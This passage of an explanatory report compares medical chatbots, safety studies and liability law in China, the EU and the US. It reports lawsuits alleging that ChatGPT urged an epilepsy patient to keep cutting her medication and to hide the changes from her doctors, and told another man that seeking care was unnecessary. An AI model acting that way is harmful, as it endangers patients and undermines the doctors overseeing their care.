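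The best-known figure for paediatrics comes from a trial at Beijing Children's Hospital, where Baichuan's AI paediatrician reportedly agreed with expert consultations 95% of the time. This is encouraging because hospitals usually call such consultations for difficult cases, but agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since the experts and the AI can make the same mistake. The figure also gives a missed case of meningitis the same weight as a disagreement over a minor detail. To support Wang's claim, the hospital would have to show that ordinary paediatricians make better decisions with the AI than without it, and that children do better as a result.

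Such evidence may come from the paediatric system and a cancer system built with the National Cancer Center, both of which Baichuan presented in July 2026. 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026) reports that both were undergoing validation in real clinical settings, but gives no results.

Hospitals may not be ready to check these systems themselves. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Ethical and Safety Risks of Healthcare LLMs in China*, wrote 12,000 questions on medical ethics and safety. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 answered 42.7% correctly, and 50.8% after further training on the same kind of material. None of the institutions they looked at had a comparable test to run before using a model in patient care. They did not test Baichuan or say how many institutions they looked at.

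### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated

Wang's critics can point to a study of a rival product, ChatGPT Health, which is OpenAI's health service for consumers. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the study in Nature Medicine on 23 February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

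The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases from 21 medical fields, each in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases. But according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overrated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases.

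ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but did worse when the danger was less obvious. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In some of these answers, according to DHInsights, it correctly identified the dangerous findings in its explanation but gave final advice that did not follow from them.

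A hallucination rate would miss this kind of failure, because every factual claim in an answer could be true while the advice to wait two days put the patient's life at risk. Baichuan's emphasis on emergencies is a sensible response, but M3's score of 75.8 on warning signs mainly shows that it asks the right questions. A study like Ramaswamy's would show whether Baichuan's models then send people to hospital in time.

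The overrated cases matter for Wang's argument about scarcity because an app that sends people with minor complaints to a doctor uses up the appointments it was supposed to save.

The study is a limited guide to Baichuan. It tested another company's product as it stood in early 2026. It also used only one response per version of a case, so it could not show what would have come out in a longer conversation, which is what M3 and M4 are designed for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but people who wonder whether to go to an emergency room still need the right answer. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, does not want to abandon such tools. He told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the need for them was real because so many people have limited access to care.

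### Patients who trust the chatbot more than the doctor

Wang himself has warned that general chatbots set patients against their doctors. In an October 2026 incident in Xuzhou, for example, a man posted a video saying he had refused a prescription for a relative because the doctor had looked the drug up on Doubao. The hospital replied that the doctor had only been checking whether the drug was suitable, found that it was not, and did not prescribe it that day.

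罗亦丹 sees a double standard in how patients view medical AI. They think a doctor who consults AI is careless, but treat the same AI as an authority when they consult it themselves. If it contradicts the doctor, they blame the doctor, who then has to defend a judgement against an AI that is not part of the consultation and bears no responsibility.

Wang's warning also applies to his own company. Baichuan sells a family-doctor app that gives patients a medical opinion before they see anyone, and that opinion can contradict the doctor's just as Doubao's can. Specialised training should make such conflicts rarer if it makes the advice more accurate, and linked evidence lets both patient and doctor examine the sources. But a patient who cannot judge whether a passage from a clinical guideline applies to their own case may only become more certain that the doctor is wrong.

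## Approval before release and liability after harm: China, the United States and the European Union

China screens a chatbot before the public can use it, but its law is unclear about who pays if the chatbot's medical advice injures someone. In the United States, no official approves a general model before release, and injured users sue. The European Union requires developers to document their models but not to get permission to release them, and its new liability rules for software apply from 9 December 2026.

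### Who approves a general model

In 2023, filing worked as a licence for Baichuan. Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, called China the first and only country to require a licence for generative AI services. Zhang also notes that by February 2023 Chinese officials had barred Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT, a foreign model, on their platforms.

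The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new one in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine developers that break these rules.

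Congress has passed no general statute on AI models, so some states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law does not allow California to hold a model back for approval. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

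The rules in China, the EU and California treat a model like Baichuan 2 very differently. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. The larger Baichuan 2 model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10²³ operations. That is a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a five-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A company releasing the same model in the EU today would probably have only the basic duties, and SB 53 would not apply. In China, Baichuan needed approval because the public could use its chatbot, regardless of how much computing was used to train the model.

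The European Commission and the White House both want lighter rules. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, an interview with a governance researcher at Fudan University, Yao (2026) says the EU's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would relax limits on the use of training data. It would also delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not the basic duties for general-purpose models. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and stop states from penalising developers when other people misuse their models. Yao doubts that the plan can win agreement even within the United States, because it has angered California and divided Republicans over states' rights.

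### China: a doctor must decide

Medical AI faces stricter rules than general chatbots. China's 2022 rules for online medical care forbid AI software from replacing a doctor. They require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription and ban AI from generating it automatically. Rui Wang (2025), in *AI in Healthcare*, finds a similar principle in documents from 2009 and 2021, which require a qualified clinician to confirm an AI diagnosis before it becomes final.

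Two authorities do most of the supervision. The National Medical Products Administration registers medical AI products as devices, and the National Health Commission oversees the hospitals that use them, according to Gil Zhang, Diana Li and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*. Zhu Shida, an executive at the genetics company BGI, said in Xinhua's *AI看病，还有几道坎要过？* (2026) that most products that failed registration did so because their makers could not make the software's reasoning transparent.

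If a patient is harmed during treatment, the Civil Code generally requires the hospital to pay when it or its staff were at fault. 杨金铭 and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能医疗中的法律风险防范*, apply this to AI. A developer or supplier is liable for defective software under product liability. The hospital is liable if a doctor used the software carelessly, or managers failed to train staff or maintain the system. Where both are at fault, 杨金铭 and colleagues would let the patient claim the full sum from either, and leave the hospital and the supplier to divide the cost afterwards.

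Company executives often give a simpler account. Wang Shirui, who runs the medical AI company Future Doctor, told Xinhua that final responsibility lies with the treating doctor. The doctor does have to make the decision, but the hospital normally pays the patient's compensation. Zhang Peng, vice-president of Zhujiang Hospital, called liability a grey area. When an AI error is hard to spot, it is unclear whether the law would blame the software, the doctor who missed it or a badly designed procedure. Requiring doctors to recheck everything would settle part of this, but as 杨金铭 and colleagues point out, it would take away much of the time that AI saves.

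All of this assumes that a doctor or hospital is involved. Shangguan News' *AI问诊荐药再到一键下单* (2026) describes platforms that analyse symptoms, interpret test results and suggest medicines at any hour, then let users order them with one click. A company can present such advice as health information, so it is uncertain whether the rules for medical care apply. The Interim Measures create no compensation scheme for users who are harmed.

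A user would probably have to prove that the provider was at fault. The Hangzhou Internet Court took that approach in a case, reported in January 2026, about a chatbot that gave false information about a university. It treated generative AI as a service, so the stricter rules for defective products did not apply. JD Health told Xinhua that its platform would accept responsibility for obvious AI errors in basic consultations, but this promise depends on the terms of its user agreement.

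Chinese commentators want the legislature to fill these gaps. Proposals in Legal Daily's *厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (2026) include writing AI's role as an assistant into law, defining how carefully a doctor must check its output, and settling who must prove that software was defective. 刘瑞爽 (2025), in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, thinks the present fault rule still works while AI has little influence on treatment. For more autonomous systems, 刘瑞爽 proposes legal duties for operators and a "reasonable AI" standard, comparable to that of a reasonable doctor.

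### The European Union: software as a product

EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The maker must produce clinical evidence, obtain a CE mark before sale and monitor the product afterwards (張冠群 2026, *醫療人工智慧的責任、監理與責任保險問題*). Many AI devices will also count as high-risk under the AI Act, which requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them. The Act as passed applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus proposal would postpone them to August 2028.

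張冠群 expects the oversight rule to affect liability. A manufacturer that provides no adequate means of checking the AI breaks a safety requirement and could face claims. If the manufacturer provided those means and the doctor ignored them, responsibility shifts towards the doctor or hospital.

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, going further than Chinese or American law. A person injured by defective software does not have to show that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows it is likely, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption. A developer that controls its product through updates is also responsible for defects its updates introduce. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay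 under the 1985 rules.

It is less clear whether bad advice from a chatbot makes the software defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still excludes information as such. A developer could therefore argue that its chatbot only supplied information. The patient would answer that the software produced the advice and that its design made it unsafe. The patient's argument seems stronger, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, composes a new answer for each reader, but no court has yet applied the new directive to such a case.

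### The United States: a regulator for devices, courts for chatbots

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also looks at intended use. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016, and the FDA's guidance, last revised in January 2026, explains the limits. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software. Baichuan's practice of linking each conclusion to its source would help meet the last condition, but links alone would not guarantee an exemption.

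Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption. But it is a device only if its maker intends it for medical use, and OpenAI disclaims that use for ChatGPT Health. The FDA can consider advertising and other evidence as well as a disclaimer, but the rule still gives companies a reason to describe medical advice as general information.

A patient whose doctor relied on bad AI advice can sue the doctor for malpractice. The developer may invoke the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer that properly warned the doctor has no separate duty to warn the patient. 張冠群 argues that this rule breaks down when the doctor cannot understand how the AI reached its answer. Developers of the few devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review have another defence, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that this approval blocks many state-law claims. The defence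 is weaker if updates have changed the software since the FDA approved it.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, has questioned whether this is fair to doctors. In a conversation that Robert Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Mello described an AI that is right twenty times, so the doctor learns to trust it, and then fails. The patient sues the doctor. Doctors may also face claims for *not* using AI once it becomes reliable enough.

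### The suit over Bowen Wan's death

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Chinese software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026. On 27 October her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

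Wan cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero, according to the complaint described in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). 罗亦丹 reports that her parents count 158 times she told ChatGPT she was worried about the reduction, and that they allege it repeatedly told her to continue. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, with anti-seizure medication in her body at a fifth of the lowest effective level. Her parents also allege that the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. No court has tested these claims.

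Two other suits made the same accusation earlier in the year. In one, over a fatal overdose, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT recommended drug doses and combinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. In the other, Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued in July after surviving a blood clot in the lungs. He alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous-system disorder, gave him a recovery plan and convinced him that seeking medical care was unnecessary and might kill him. He has also asked the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not designed to replace professional care, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

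The accusation of unlicensed practice may not determine how much anyone recovers. California wrote its licensing law for people, and a court would have to decide whether a company can break it through software. The overdose suit also relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes. Under that law, courts can issue orders and require the return of money, but they can't award damages for a death. Compensation would have to come from claims such as negligence or defective design.

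For those claims, Wan's parents must connect the advice to her death. The low drug level is evidence that the reduction contributed to it. They must also persuade the court that she would not have stopped the drug without the advice. The record of her worries could help, because it suggests that she hesitated and that the answers affected what she did.

### One piece of wrong advice under three systems

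Suppose that a chatbot tells a patient with epilepsy to reduce a drug too quickly, and the patient has a seizure and is injured. The likely claims depend on whether a doctor approved the change:

| System | Patient acts alone | Doctor approves the advice |
|---|---|---|
| China | Claim against the provider, probably with proof of fault | Hospital pays if the doctor was at fault; the supplier may also be liable for a defective device |
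| European Union | Claim against the developer without proof of fault, if the court finds the software defective | Same claim, plus one against the doctor or hospital under national law |
| United States | Negligence and product claims against the developer, as in the Wan case | Malpractice claim against the doctor, and perhaps claims against the hospital and developer |

In China the doctor's approval makes the patient's claim easier because it involves a hospital with established duties. In the United States it can help the developer, who may argue that it had to warn the doctor rather than the patient, and that the doctor should have caught the mistake. Much of that argument fails under the EU's directive, because a doctor's error does not reduce what the developer of a defective product owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor afterwards.

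A patient who acts on a chatbot's advice without seeing a doctor has the most difficulty winning compensation in China and probably the least in the EU. Courts in all three systems can reduce compensation if the patient was careless, for instance by ignoring a clear warning to see a doctor first. Such a warning would count for less if the chatbot then gave an exact dosing schedule.

### Where Baichuan draws the line

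There are no known remarks by Wang Xiaochuan on who should pay when medical AI causes harm, or on European regulation. His August 2023 comment on American open models was about competition.

Baichuan has been clearer about what doctors must do. At a Tsinghua University forum in May 2026, where Wang presented the M4 model, Baichuan said human doctors must keep diagnosis, prescribing and surgery, which take up about 5% of the time in medical care, according to Huanqiu's *“AI 医疗新范式”学术论坛举办* (2026). The company assigned the AI family doctor the other 95%, which includes preparing for appointments, explaining results, managing medication and monitoring patients at home.

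This division fits the Chinese ban on AI prescriptions, but it does not cover the Wan case. Wan already had a prescription, and the alleged harm came from advice on how to change it between appointments. Baichuan assigns medication management to the AI. A reminder to take a tablet carries little risk, but an answer about skipping a dose or reducing it can amount to a new treatment decision. To follow its own principle, the company would need to send such questions to a doctor.

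Qiao Jie, a reproductive medicine specialist at the same forum, objected to the term "AI doctor". She said a doctor is someone who bears legal responsibility for medical acts, so AI can only be an assistant. California has a law that addresses a similar concern, and since January 2026 it has barred AI products from using titles that falsely imply a licensed health professional. Baichuan still calls Bai Xiaoyi an "AI family doctor", which invites patients to give it the trust that Qiao reserves for someone who can be held accountable.

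### Do China's rules burden developers or help them?

Angela Zhang reports that industry experts warned China's long list of duties could hold back innovation. The government's campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had already frightened investors. Lawyers she cites also found the security assessment for generative AI more demanding than earlier reviews of online services.

Zhang argues that the rules help industry and do little to protect the public. She thinks they matter mainly as a signal to companies and investors. By softening its draft and writing support for AI into the final text, the government showed that it wanted the industry to grow. The rules also helped to coordinate ministries, local governments and businesses around that goal. In her view, the state has little reason to be strict, because it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys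 their products. American chip controls and a weak economy strengthened the case for leniency. She warns that leniency could leave regulation behind the technology and lead to accidents.

Yao views the same link between rules and growth more favourably. He argues that clear limits reduce uncertainty for companies and that frequent small changes suit AI better than one comprehensive law. He also thinks it is worth discussing whether the filing system needs reform.

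The evidence supports each side on different duties. Political content rules impose a burden, and the refusals of Baichuan's 2023 model suggest that users bear some of it. Zhang's claim about weak protection fits consumer health chatbots well, since an injured user in China has no clear route to compensation. It fits hospital software less well, because device registration and the doctor's duty to decide protect patients. She wrote in 2024, before China issued its detailed testing standards, but those standards leave compensation to the general law. A statute that made providers pay for injuries from their chatbots' medical advice would be good evidence against her argument.
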